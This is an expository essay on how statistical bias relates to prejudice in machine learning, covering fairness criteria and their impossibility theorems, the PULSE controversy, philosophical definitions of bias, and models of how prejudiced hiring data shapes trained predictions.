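# How statistical bias and prejudice are related in machine learning

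## What "bias" means in statistics and in social life

In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value of the thing it estimates. In law and ordinary speech, bias is prejudice, which means unjustifiably treating or judging people unfavourably because of their social group. Machine learning, in which programs derive rules from examples, uses the word in both senses, sometimes about the same system. *Introduction*, the first chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, illustrates both with Amazon. If the company's predicted delivery times were a few hours too early on average, that would be statistical bias. A 2016 investigation of its free same-day delivery found that in many American cities the service reached White residents at more than twice the rate for Black residents. People often call this gap bias too. A service that favoured ZIP codes ending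 in an odd digit would not have caused the same outcry, because the complaint rests on the history of racial segregation rather than on an error in an estimate.

A neutral name for such a gap is "group disparity", which means any measured difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors, whether or not prejudice caused it. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) surveyed how researchers use the word "bias". They concluded that a bias in building a model may or may not affect how the model treats people, and that the effect can be good or bad.

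### A hiring model and its labels

Suppose a company wants a model to screen job applicants, who come from group A or group B. The company has *features* for each applicant, such as a test score and years of experience. For past applicants, it also has a *label*, the recorded answer that the model is trained to predict. The training algorithm searches a family of formulas that turn features into a prediction. It keeps the formula with the smallest total mismatch, commonly the sum of (prediction − label)² over all past applicants. This sum compares predictions only with the recorded labels, so the model depends heavily on what the company recorded.

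If the label is "hired", the model learns to reproduce past recruiters' decisions. Where those recruiters turned down good applicants from group B, an accurate model will reject similar people and still score high on accuracy. Hellström and colleagues point out that such a model is exactly right for forecasting what a bank or an employer will decide. It becomes a problem when the bank or employer uses it to make the decision.

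The label "performed well" records an outcome, so the recruiters' opinions don't enter it directly, although the company can observe performance only for the people they hired (the problem of selective labels). The textbook's second chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, treats copying past decisions and predicting outcomes as separate forms of automation with separate dangers. It also warns that many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target reproduce human judgement. Review scores carry over any prejudices the managers have, and even sales counts depend on how customers respond to the salesperson.

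Suppose 200 people apply from each group, and the company would record 100 of those in A and 80 of those in B as good performers if it hired them. These shares, 50% and 40%, are the groups' *base rates*. We can set aside for now why they differ.

### Bias in estimates, in learners and in data

An estimator is a recipe for turning data into a guess about an unknown quantity. Its bias is

bias = E[estimate] − true value,

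where E stands for the average over all the samples that chance might have delivered. Its variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and that average, in other words how much the guess jumps about from sample to sample. The expected squared error is bias² + variance, which means that zero bias is no guarantee of a good estimate.

Suppose the company wants to estimate group B's base rate, which is actually 40%, from the records of ten randomly chosen members. The obvious estimate, the share of the ten who performed well, has no bias and a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.024. A more cautious analyst averages that share with 50%. This estimate is 45% on average, a bias of 0.05, but its variance is only a quarter as large, 0.006. Its expected squared error is 0.0025 + 0.006 = 0.0085, about a third of the unbiased estimate's, so the biased estimate is better here. It also overrates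 group B by five points on average, though the analyst isn't favoring the group. If the true rate were 60%, the same method would underrate the group by the same amount.

*Inductive bias* is the set of assumptions by which a learning algorithm prefers one pattern to another when both fit the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that no learner can do without it. Ten yes-or-no features, for example, allow 1,024 different applicant profiles. Suppose the company has records covering 400 of them. A learner with no preferences must keep every possible rule that agrees with the records, and for each of the 624 remaining profiles, exactly half of those rules predict success and half predict failure. The learner therefore can't make a prediction about a new profile without some prior preference, such as for straight lines or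 short rules. According to Hellström and colleagues, too weak a preference lets noise in the data shape the formula, while too strong a preference makes the formula fit old and new cases equally badly. A strong inductive bias often lowers variance but introduces some estimator bias.

Data can also be biased before any learning begins. *Sampling bias* is the over- or under-representation of part of the population. Boston's Street Bump app detected potholes through the sensors in residents' phones, so its data under-represented poorer districts and those with many elderly people, where fewer residents owned smartphones. More data can fix this kind of problem. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a heart-attack detector that misses too many cases in women because it has seen too few of them. Adding records of women who had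 heart attacks and retraining the model improves it. More data would do little for a hiring model trained on the label "hired" if recruiters had been underrating women, because the additional records would reflect the same underrating.

*Measurement bias* is systematic error in recorded data. It matters most in the label. Often the quantity of interest can't be measured, so a *proxy label* is used instead, as when a study of reoffending counts new arrests because nobody can count new crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, the proxy may carry that difference into the system's decisions, as the Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness* notes. Systematic error in labels, often larger for one group than another, is called *label bias*. *Introduction* argues that error in the target is guaranteed to distort predictions of the quantity of interest, whereas error in a feature need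 not. A training algorithm can learn to correct for a test that reads ten points low for group B if the features reveal who belongs to B, but it has nothing against which to correct the label.

### Why an employer might treat group B worse

Economists distinguish several motives for discrimination that look alike from outside. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker modelled dislike as a taste that an employer will pay to satisfy. An employer with this taste treats a worker from group B on wage *w* as if they cost *w*(1 + *d*), where *d* measures the strength of the aversion, and so turns away people who would have been profitable to hire. This is called *taste-based discrimination*, and an employer who practises it may still have accurate beliefs about everyone.

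*Statistical discrimination*, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described in the early 1970s, can occur without any dislike. Suppose the company holds an interview that 75% of good performers and 25% of poor performers pass, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 75 good and 25 poor performers pass, so someone who passes has a 75% chance of being a good performer. In group B, 60 good and 30 poor performers pass, so the chance is 67%. A company that insists on 70% will hire everyone who passes from A and nobody from B, including the 60 who would have done well. The company's arithmetic is correct, but those 60 people can object that it judged them by other people's records. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the company prejudiced.

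If the company wrongly believes that only 20% of group B would perform well, it will estimate that 30 good and 40 poor performers pass. It will then give a candidate from B who passes a 43% chance of performing well, when the true figure is 67%. This is a *mistaken stereotype*. The two senses of bias are closest here, because the belief about the group is an estimate with a large systematic error, and the error affects people because of their group. Good records could correct the belief, but an employer who acts on it and hires nobody from B will never collect them.

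A model can discriminate statistically even without a column for group membership. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that deleting the column is ineffective because other features encode the same information. For example, the age at which someone began programming correlates with gender in many societies, but deleting it would also remove information relevant to a programming job.

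### Four fairness criteria

Since motives are hard to observe, and a model has none, researchers mostly test for fairness by comparing rates between groups. Four criteria are common, and Hardt and colleagues introduced two of them, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

- *Demographic parity*: the company hires the same share of applicants from each group.
- *Equal opportunity*: among applicants who would perform well, it hires the same share from each group.
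- *Equalized odds*: equal opportunity holds, and among applicants who would perform poorly it also hires the same share from each group.
- *Calibration*: of the people with a given score, say 75%, that same percentage perform well, in each group.

To see how one kind of bias can occur without the other, suppose a model replaces the interview and gives each applicant a score of either 75% or 25%. In group A, 100 people get the high score and 100 get the low one. In group B, 60 get the high score and 140 get the low one. The scores are calibrated, so in each group three quarters of the high scorers and one quarter of the low scorers would perform well. The table compares four ways of hiring from these scores. When a rule hires only some of the people with a given score, the company chooses among them by lot, and the table gives the average result.

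| Hiring rule | Hired, of 200 | Good performers hired | Poor performers hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high scorers | A 100, B 60 | A 75 of 100, B 45 of 80 | A 25 of 100, B 15 of 120 |
| Demographic parity | A 80, B 80 | A 60 of 100, B 50 of 80 | A 20 of 100, B 30 of 120 |
| Equal opportunity | A 100, B 120 | A 75 of 100, B 60 of 80 | A 25 of 100, B 60 of 120 |
| Equalized odds | A 80, B 72 | A 60 of 100, B 48 of 80 | A 20 of 100, B 24 of 120 |

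Hiring all the high scorers produces 100 mistakes, counting both poor performers hired and good ones rejected. The rules in the other rows produce between 116 and 130. No rule based on these scores produces fewer than 100, so hiring all the high scorers is the *Bayes-optimal classifier* for the information available. It rejects 44% of the good performers in group B and 25% of those in group A, even though nobody in this example dislikes group B or holds a false belief about it.

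Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a company choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out even perfect prediction, which here would mean hiring 100 people from A and 80 from B. Equalized odds permits perfect prediction, but meeting it with an ordinary score generally takes a different cutoff for each group and sometimes a lottery, as in the last row. Calibration is a weak requirement. *Classification*, the textbook's third chapter, reports that a standard model trained on American census data to predict income came out close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes without any intervention. When developers build one of these criteria into training as a *fairness constraint*, they remove candidate formulas from the search. Hellström and colleagues observe that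 this amounts to adding inductive bias to reduce a disparity.

### Why the criteria conflict

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, calibration and equal error rates cannot all hold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores, using a version of equal error rates in which good performers must have the same average score in both groups, and poor performers likewise. A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its good performers and *x* that of its poor ones. Calibration forces the group's overall average score to equal *p*, so

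*p* = *p·y* + (1 − *p*)*·x*.

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for two different values of *p*. It can do so only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means prediction is perfect. In the example, the good performers average 62.5% in group A and 53% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can be approximately satisfied only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

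Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a matching result for yes-or-no decisions. Write TPR for the share of good performers hired and FPR for the share of poor performers hired. Then the share of hires who turn out well is

TPR·*p* / (TPR·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*)).

The interview described earlier had a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25% in both groups, and this formula gives 75% for A and 67% for B. A pass meant less for B than for A because the error rates were equal. The exceptions are narrow. A rule that never hires a poor performer avoids this difference. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also notes that equal opportunity alone is compatible with equal success rates among hires, though the FPRs are then unequal. For example, the company could hire 75 of A's high scorers, chosen by lot, and all 60 of B's. In each group, three quarters of the hires would perform well and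 the company would hire 56% of the good performers, but it would hire about 19% of the poor performers in A and 12.5% in B.

The conflict is between the calibration and error rates of the same thing, either the score or the decision. *Classification* makes this distinction, and the last row of the table illustrates it, since the scores remain calibrated while the hiring decisions satisfy equalized odds.

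The theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica showed that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings in the data. Because the two groups had different re-arrest rates, an imperfect tool had to fail one of these tests.

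Which failure is worse depends partly on whether one is an employer or an applicant. An employer mostly wants a given score to mean the same thing for everyone. Applicants care about their chances of being hired given what they can do. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adds that unequal error rates may change who applies and who acquires the skills. If able people in group B expect to be rejected more often, fewer of them may train for the job, and a difference in base rates could then sustain itself.

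All four criteria use only group membership, the prediction and the recorded label, and Hardt and colleagues proved that tests of this kind cannot always distinguish situations with different causes. For example, the base rates of 50% and 40% could arise with or without prejudiced reviews, and the table would be the same. Perhaps group B had worse schools and 80 of its 200 applicants really would perform well. Or perhaps 100 of them would, as in group A, but prejudiced managers would give 20 of those a bad review.

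## Conceptual arguments on whether statistical bias and prejudice are one kind of thing

In June 2020 a Twitter user ran a blurred photograph of Barack Obama through PULSE, a Duke University program that sharpens coarse pictures of faces, and it produced the face of a white man. When an academic called the picture a warning about bias in AI, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine learning systems "are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the network behind PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was sick of this framing and answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) covers the exchange, which ended about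 a week later.

LeCun objected that he had never said systems are biased *only* when data is biased. The Gradient, an online magazine that collected the posts, quotes him listing five causes of "societal" bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the training objective and the way people deploy the system. He excluded inductive bias as a separate matter. He claimed that data is the main source of societal bias because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, and that training on equal numbers of examples from each category is the most efficient remedy.

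Gebru took a broader view in a conference tutorial described in VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*. She argued that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics, and asked her colleagues to look at how people use computer vision to marginalize others. If a police force tracked one minority with a face recognizer that worked equally well on everyone, her objection would be just as strong, even though there would be nothing left for LeCun's remedy to fix.

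Even for PULSE, the data were only part of the explanation. PULSE uses a generator, a network already trained to produce realistic faces. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) explains that PULSE searches the generator's possible outputs for one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. Many different faces can match. PULSE's developers cited a study of artificially generated faces in which 72.6% were White and 10.1% Black. When they trained their system on more diverse data, it got race right 79% to 90% of the time, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

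That supports LeCun. However, a method can also enlarge an imbalance that comes from the data. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) compared PULSE with another method, posterior sampling, on pictures of cats and dogs. PULSE got almost all the cats wrong in one test and almost all the dogs in another, favouring the majority each time, while posterior sampling made fairly balanced errors. The difference could arise from how each method chooses among possible matches. If 70% of the faces that match a blurred picture are white, a method that always picks the most common kind will return a white face every time, while one that draws from the matches at random will do so 70% of the time.

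### Keeping the two senses apart

Part of the disagreement was over two meanings of the word "bias". In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had distinguished the neutral, technical bias of statistics from "bias of moral import". By the second they meant unfair discrimination, which is denying people an opportunity or a good, or giving them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) takes their paper as a starting point.

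In the hiring example, the cautious analyst pulls the estimate of group B's success rate towards 50%, while a manager turns away good applicants from B out of bigotry. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's division, the analyst falls on the neutral side and the manager on the moral side, which seems right.

They then sorted moral bias by its origin, which is less convincing. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as a screen too small to show every option. Emergent bias appears in use, for example when users cannot read the instructions. Stinson points out that Street Bump, the pothole app, fits all three categories. Wealth already determined who owned smartphones, the app depended on technology that only some phones had, and its designers misjudged who would use it.

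In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of bias in data. They define statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. *Societal bias* refers to objectionable social structures that even a representative and accurate sample would record. The two overlap where racist policing makes arrests a worse measure of crime for one race than for another. Measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the societal bias would remain, because crime rates also reflect social conditions and decisions about what to define as a crime.

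This distinction explains much of the argument over PULSE. Adding faces from Senegal would correct a sample that misrepresents the world's population, but it would not help where the sample is accurate and people have reason to object to the world it describes.

The analyst and the manager are harder to classify under this split. Mitchell and colleagues note that statisticians apply "bias" to estimators, not to data. The analyst's sample may be representative, in which case the bias comes entirely from how the analyst uses it. The manager's past decisions could belong in either category, depending on whether a model is supposed to predict whom the company hires or who deserves the job.

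Mitchell and colleagues also describe a case in which measurement goes wrong without any hostile decision. Some lenders' records count only loans repaid through formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally, so the records understate how reliably their members repay.

### Attempts at a single definition

Some philosophers think that one definition can cover both statistical bias and prejudice. Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), describes bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, says this view explains why people who disagree about whether a decision was biased often disagree about which norm applied to it. Johnson says it also explains why people who check their own conduct against their own norms usually find that they meet them, while others seem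 to fall short.

On Kelly's account, the bigoted manager is clearly biased, because turning people away out of contempt breaks a moral norm of respect and ignoring their qualifications breaks a norm of following the evidence. The analyst's case is harder because the estimate is not right on average but can have a smaller expected squared error than the unbiased alternative. Whether it is biased in Kelly's sense therefore depends on whether the genuine norm for estimating a rate is to be right on average or to minimize expected squared error. A statistician would call the estimate biased either way, without meaning it as a criticism.

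The term "bias" does not always match the idea of a systematic departure. Always pronouncing "Gödel" as "girdle" is Johnson's example of a systematic departure that nobody would call a bias. Conversely, vision scientists call human vision's built-in assumption that light comes from above a bias, although it usually helps us see correctly. Kelly answers that neutral talk of bias, as in "a biased coin", refers to a broken symmetry.

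Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias entirely this way, as any violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. When a bias is unacceptable, it is because it makes something less accurate, distributes things unfairly, or breaks a valid rule of procedure. On this definition, the analyst's estimate is biased because its errors lean one way, but the bias is acceptable if it reduces total error. The manager's bias is unacceptable because it is unfair. Hospital records that show more prostate cancer in men than in women are also biased, but Waters and Honenberger say this bias requires no action.

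This definition fits almost everything, but if every relevant asymmetry is a bias, it doesn't help with the more interesting question of which asymmetries are unfair. Waters and Honenberger call it acceptable for a prostate cancer model to have a higher false positive rate for men, and unacceptable for a model of reoffending to have a higher false positive rate for African Americans. The two gaps have the same form, so telling them apart requires beliefs about medicine, race and punishment that come from outside the definition.

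Johnson begins with the problem that every learner's evidence fits more than one conclusion. On her functional view, a bias is whatever systematically guides a mind or a machine to one of these conclusions when the evidence alone can't. For example, a shaded disc on a page could be flat, a bump or a dent. Our visual system assumes that light comes from above, so we see a bump or a dent, depending on the shading. The opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea creature lit from below. The closest concept in computing is inductive bias.

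Johnson argues that social bias has the same function, with group membership as the input and a supposed trait as the output. She imagines three evaluators who reject a woman named Mary for graduate study in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Ms. O sincerely professes equality but finds Mary somehow less suitable. MatGPT is a program that compares applicants with past successes, most of whom were men. All three get from "woman" to "unsuitable", Mr. T through an explicit belief, Ms. O through an unconscious association and MatGPT through a measure of similarity.

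This matters in practice because the same bias may need different treatment depending on what carries it. Johnson suggests that reasoning and argument can counteract biases in thought, while biases in perception need repeated exposure to people who don't fit the stereotype. Presumably neither method would reduce bias in MatGPT.

The functional view fits the analyst, whose pull towards 50% is a useful assumption that the records didn't supply. But it leaves out some of what statisticians call bias. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy has a systematic error, but it isn't choosing between hypotheses. The view also leaves out some bigotry. Gary Becker's employer can dislike workers from group B while judging their abilities accurately, so the dislike doesn't resolve any uncertainty. Johnson's account works best for stereotypes, which involve both estimation and prejudice.

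Johnson thinks that her view and Kelly's complement each other, because hers explains what good and bad biases share and his explains what makes the bad ones bad. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, reach a modest version of the same conclusion. They describe algorithmic bias as systematic deviation from a standard, and call it statistical, moral or social depending on the standard. They add that some statistically biased behaviour is morally fine and some statistically unbiased predictions are morally unacceptable. Statistical bias and prejudice probably have no more in common than being deviations of this kind, and finding one is not evidence of the other without a reason to connect them.

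### Whether an algorithm itself can be biased

A stronger view than LeCun's is that algorithms are mathematics and so can't be biased at all. Fazelpour and Danks compare this to saying that a hammer is never biased, though people may use it in biased ways.

Stinson replies that the argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "algorithm". If it means bare logic, she agrees that calling it biased would be silly. If it means a whole system at work in society, such as face recognition used by the police, it obviously can be biased. She uses a meaning between these, common in computer science, in which an algorithm is a finite set of rules for a particular task. The same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another.

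Stinson's example is alphabetical order. Using it to split the queue at a conference desk hurts nobody. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards used it to assign children to online classes and were slow to hire enough teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet were left without teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson found in American census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Fixing the data could not have solved this problem. She also recalls supervising an exam in a hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. They had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so the sorting did not disadvantage them.

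The alphabetical rule affected which children waited, although someone defending it as neutral could blame the slow hiring instead. If the boards had filled the classes by lottery, the same delay would have fallen on children of every background. Stinson's distinction between the location of a bias and responsibility for it lets us locate the bias in the rule and still hold the people who chose it responsible.

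The case shows less about statistical bias, because the school boards made no estimates that could be wrong. As far as we know, they also did not treat any child worse because of ethnicity, so neither statistical bias nor prejudice caused the disparity between groups. Stinson, following Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, still calls the disparity unfair discrimination.

Stinson's argument about *k-means* is closer to machine learning. This method sorts data into *k* clusters by placing *k* centres to minimise the total distance from the points to their nearest centres. She cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues showing that, when there are two centres, both can end up in a large, spread-out group, leaving a small, distant group with none.

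Suppose a planner wants to place two clinics on a road. Fifty people from the majority live at kilometre 0 and fifty at kilometre 10, while four people from a minority live at kilometre 20. Placing the clinics at 0 and 10 minimizes total travel at 40 kilometres, all of it by the four minority residents. If the planner instead minimizes the larger of the two groups' average journeys, the second clinic moves to about kilometre 16.7. People in each group then travel about 3.3 kilometres on average, but the total rises to about 347 kilometres.

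The map is accurate under both plans, and the planner needn't dislike anyone, but the choice of objective determines who does the travelling. Stinson makes the same objection to training models to maximize average accuracy, which tends to favour whatever works for the majority. Sara Hooker has argued similarly against those who blame only data. Stinson also cites the UK's 2020 exam-grading model, where in her view the fault lay in the model and not in its records. Calling the first plan for the clinics "just mathematics" hides the choice of objective, though this doesn't show that the second plan is right, since the extra 307 kilometres of travel is a real drawback.

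Fazelpour and Danks describe a similar choice for universities that predict "student success". If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, defining success by first-year grades will make them look weaker than second-year grades would. An admissions office that uses the prediction may then reject more of them. The university could instead use the same code to direct extra support to them.

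### The four combinations

If statistical bias and prejudice were one thing, we should never find one without the other. All four combinations occur.

The analyst's estimate has statistical bias without prejudice. A more troubling example is the blood-oxygen monitor. Stinson reports that some of these devices, calibrated for lighter skin, often fail to detect clinically important oxygen levels in people with dark skin. The harm is serious and falls on one group. It may result from negligence, which Stinson, borrowing from the philosopher Heather Douglas, describes as being unaware of a risk one should have known about. But a device has no attitudes, and its errors don't establish that its makers had hostile ones. An engineer can correct the errors without determining whether the makers were prejudiced.

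A decision can be prejudiced without statistical bias. Suppose the hiring company correctly estimates that a candidate from group B who passes the interview has a 67% chance of performing well. It would hire someone from group A with the same chance, but it rejects this candidate because it dislikes group B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example in which prejudice causes statistical bias. An employer wants reliable staff and consults references from former employers, who call women unreliable for absences that they would overlook in men. If 20% of each sex is really unreliable, but the references describe 20% of the men and 35% of the women that way, the extra 15 points are statistical bias in the record, caused by the former employers' prejudice. The new employer who trusts the references takes on the error without sharing the prejudice, so the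 cause and its effect are found in different people's work. In some models, however, more prejudice in past decisions makes the trained model more favourable to the group that faced it.

The remaining cases involve neither statistical bias nor prejudice. Nobody finds the prostate cancer records troubling, but many people are troubled by the loan case in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*. In that case, a bank's algorithm approves fewer applicants from an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears when we compare people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority are worse off on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work, so they really are less likely to repay. The predictions are accurate and the bank has no ill will toward the minority. Mitchell and colleagues would call this societal bias.

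### Whether an accurate prediction can wrong someone

Some philosophers think the bank's algorithm is fair even if the world is unfair. Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, argues that fairness requires only one of the common statistical criteria, calibration within groups, which means that a score must be the same evidence about everyone who receives it. His example sorts people into two rooms, so that no history of injustice can influence the judgment about fairness. Benjamin Eva says each group's average score should track its actual rate, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. The encyclopedia gives airport screening as a counterexample, since people think it is fair to scan everyone's bags even though some passengers pose less risk than others.

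Others reject the idea that rooms can stand in for races. Deborah Hellman argues that when injustice has made people poor and a bank refuses them loans because they are poor, the bank *compounds* the injustice by carrying it into a new area of their lives. This gives the bank a moral reason not to refuse them, though other reasons can outweigh it. Benjamin Eidelson appeals to consequences, arguing that inequality along racial lines does damage and that algorithms can entrench it. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone object when a model is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without unreasonably burdening everyone else. They think past injustice gives us reasons to care about such a gap that we would lack in some imaginable worlds. By their test, the bank's algorithm would be objectionable only if it were also less accurate for the minority.

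These positions conflict less than they seem to, since Hedden judges a score and Hellman judges what someone does with it. A bank could accept that its score is fair and still offer rejected applicants a smaller loan or help with building savings. The remaining disagreement is about whether the bank owes them this, when it did nothing to make them poor. It doesn't if unfairness always consists in a mistake or an insult, but it may if people can also act unfairly by passing on an old injustice.

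*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* objects to settling the question by definition. When regulators or campaigners call an algorithm biased, they are demanding that someone change it. According to the article, such demands are legitimate only if nobody could reasonably reject them. It argues that common definitions of algorithmic bias fail this test because they assume that inequality is bad in itself and that contributing to a structural injustice is always wrong. It adds that calling the term purely descriptive does not solve the problem, since listeners will still hear an accusation.

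The article's main example is a program that detects diabetic eye disease. Trained human graders catch 90% of the cases that need a specialist. The program catches 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else, so all patients do better with it, but a gap opens between M and the rest. Egalitarians will find something wrong with that gap, even if they would still use the program. Someone who thinks justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone may find nothing wrong with it. The article concludes that nobody in a position of public influence should call the program biased. If the program caught only 89% of the cases in M, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and even libertarians could object that a doctor who used it was deceiving patients.

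This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it depends on a rule that is open to dispute. The article accepts that, where reasonable theories of justice disagree, the least demanding one prevails in public. People who hold a more demanding theory could reasonably reject that rule, because it lets the most permissive view override all the others. The article's objection also doesn't affect the measurement. The program misses 30 of every 1,000 patients in group M who need a specialist, and none of those outside the group. Doctors and developers can report that difference and try to reduce it without first agreeing on a theory of justice.

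## Mathematical models of how prejudice in data reaches the output

A company's past prejudice can affect its data in two ways. It can limit whose performance the company sees, because a manager who rejects an applicant never finds out how that person would have done. It can also distort the company's records, as when a manager gives a good worker a bad review. Prejudice in hiring can make a model trained on the data more favourable to the group the manager disliked, while prejudice in reviews either makes the model less favourable to that group or has no effect.

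### Prejudice in who gets hired

Many people expect a model trained on prejudiced decisions to repeat them, an idea often shortened to "bias in, bias out". *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) examines this idea with a mathematical model that combines three conditions. The data have selective labels, covering only the people hired. The hiring manager had a taste for discrimination of the kind Gary Becker described. The manager also saw something relevant that the data lack, such as how a candidate came across in the interview.

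Rambachan and Roth mainly discuss police searches, but they show that the same mathematics applies to hiring. A hiring manager estimates each applicant's probability of success from everything the manager can see, whether or not it is recorded. The manager hires an applicant from group A if that probability is at least *c*, but hires one from group B only if it is at least *c* + *τ*, where *τ* measures the manager's prejudice against group B. A developer then trains a model on the records without correcting for how the manager chose whom to hire.

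Suppose 200 people apply from each of groups A and B, and all 400 have identical records. In each group, 100 are strong candidates who would succeed with probability 0.8, and 100 are weaker candidates who would succeed with probability 0.4. Only the manager can tell the strong candidates from the weaker ones. The manager requires a probability of success of at least 0.3 from A and 0.5 from B, and so hires everyone in A but only the strong candidates in B. The developer could use these records in three ways.

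| What the model predicts | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using only the people hired | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Whether the manager hires the person | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Success, counting everyone not hired as a failure | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An unprejudiced manager would have hired all of B too, and B's scores would have matched A's in every row. The manager's prejudice therefore raised B's score from 0.6 to 0.8 in the top row, which is *bias reversal*. It lowered B's score in the other two rows, which is *bias inheritance*.

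Rambachan and Roth proved that these directions hold generally in their model. When the manager raises the bar for B, the hires from B with the lowest chances of success drop out, so the average success of the remaining hires can only rise or stay the same. If the label is "hired", or if the developer records a failure for everyone the manager rejected, a higher bar can only change labels from yes to no. Both kinds of label are common. Developers often train hiring software on past hiring decisions, and some medical models treat untested conditions as absent.

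In this example, prejudice creates a statistical bias in B's favour. The model trained on hires overestimates B's success rate, which is actually 0.6, by 20 percentage points. Rambachan and Roth warn against confusing the size of such an error with its direction. As the manager becomes more prejudiced, the model's predictions for B become less accurate but more favourable.

Prejudice in police searches can make a model's predictions more accurate. Suppose that half the pedestrians with a certain record have a 30% chance of carrying contraband, the other half have a 10% chance, and officers can tell them apart. If officers search only the higher-risk half of White pedestrians, they will find contraband in 30% of those searches. If prejudice leads them to search every Black pedestrian, they will find it in 20%. A model trained on the searches will score Black pedestrians at 20%, which is correct,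 and White pedestrians at 30%, which is too high. Prejudice has removed the statistical bias from the predictions for Black pedestrians, and the model is again more favourable to the group that the officers mistreated.

Bias reversal raises B's score relative to what it would have been under a less prejudiced manager. It does not guarantee that B will score higher than A, since B might have had a lower score to begin with, and Rambachan and Roth do not claim that the resulting model is fair. Bias reversal also does not help the 100 people whom the manager has already rejected. The effect has a limit, because in the example the manager would reject even B's strong candidates once *τ* exceeded 0.5, leaving the developer with no results from B. Favouritism has the opposite effect. If the manager had hired everyone in B and only the stronger half of A, the model of success would have favoured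 A.

Removing the group-membership column changes the result only if the other features don't reveal the same information. In the example, all the records are identical, so they reveal nothing about the group. Of the 300 people hired, 200 succeed, so a model without the column gives everyone a score of 0.67. Prejudice against B has now raised A's score as well as B's. Where other features partly reveal the group, Rambachan and Roth found that the gap between groups can move in either direction. The direction depends on whether the people near the manager's cutoff have records more typical of one group or the other.

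### A manager who knows no more than the data

Bias reversal requires the manager to have extra information. If the manager cannot tell strong candidates from weak ones and, out of dislike, hires only a random half of B, those 100 hires will include about 50 strong and 50 weak candidates, and 60 will succeed. A model of success among hires gives B a score of 0.6, which is exactly right and the same as A's, so the prejudice does not affect the prediction.

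This works because, among people from the same group with the same record, those hired are a random sample of those who applied. In symbols,

P(success | record, group, hired) = P(success | record, group).

The other two labels still reflect the prejudice. A model that predicts hiring gives B 0.5, and a model that counts people who weren't hired as failures gives B 0.3. The second figure is lower than before because the manager no longer picks the best people.

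Real managers probably fall between these cases. If the manager classifies candidates correctly three times out of four and hires the candidates from B who seem strong, 70% of them will succeed, and the model will overrate B by 10 points instead of 20. Rambachan and Roth proved that more prejudice against B still makes the model more favourable to B when the manager's estimates contain random error, provided the error follows a suitable distribution, such as the bell curve.

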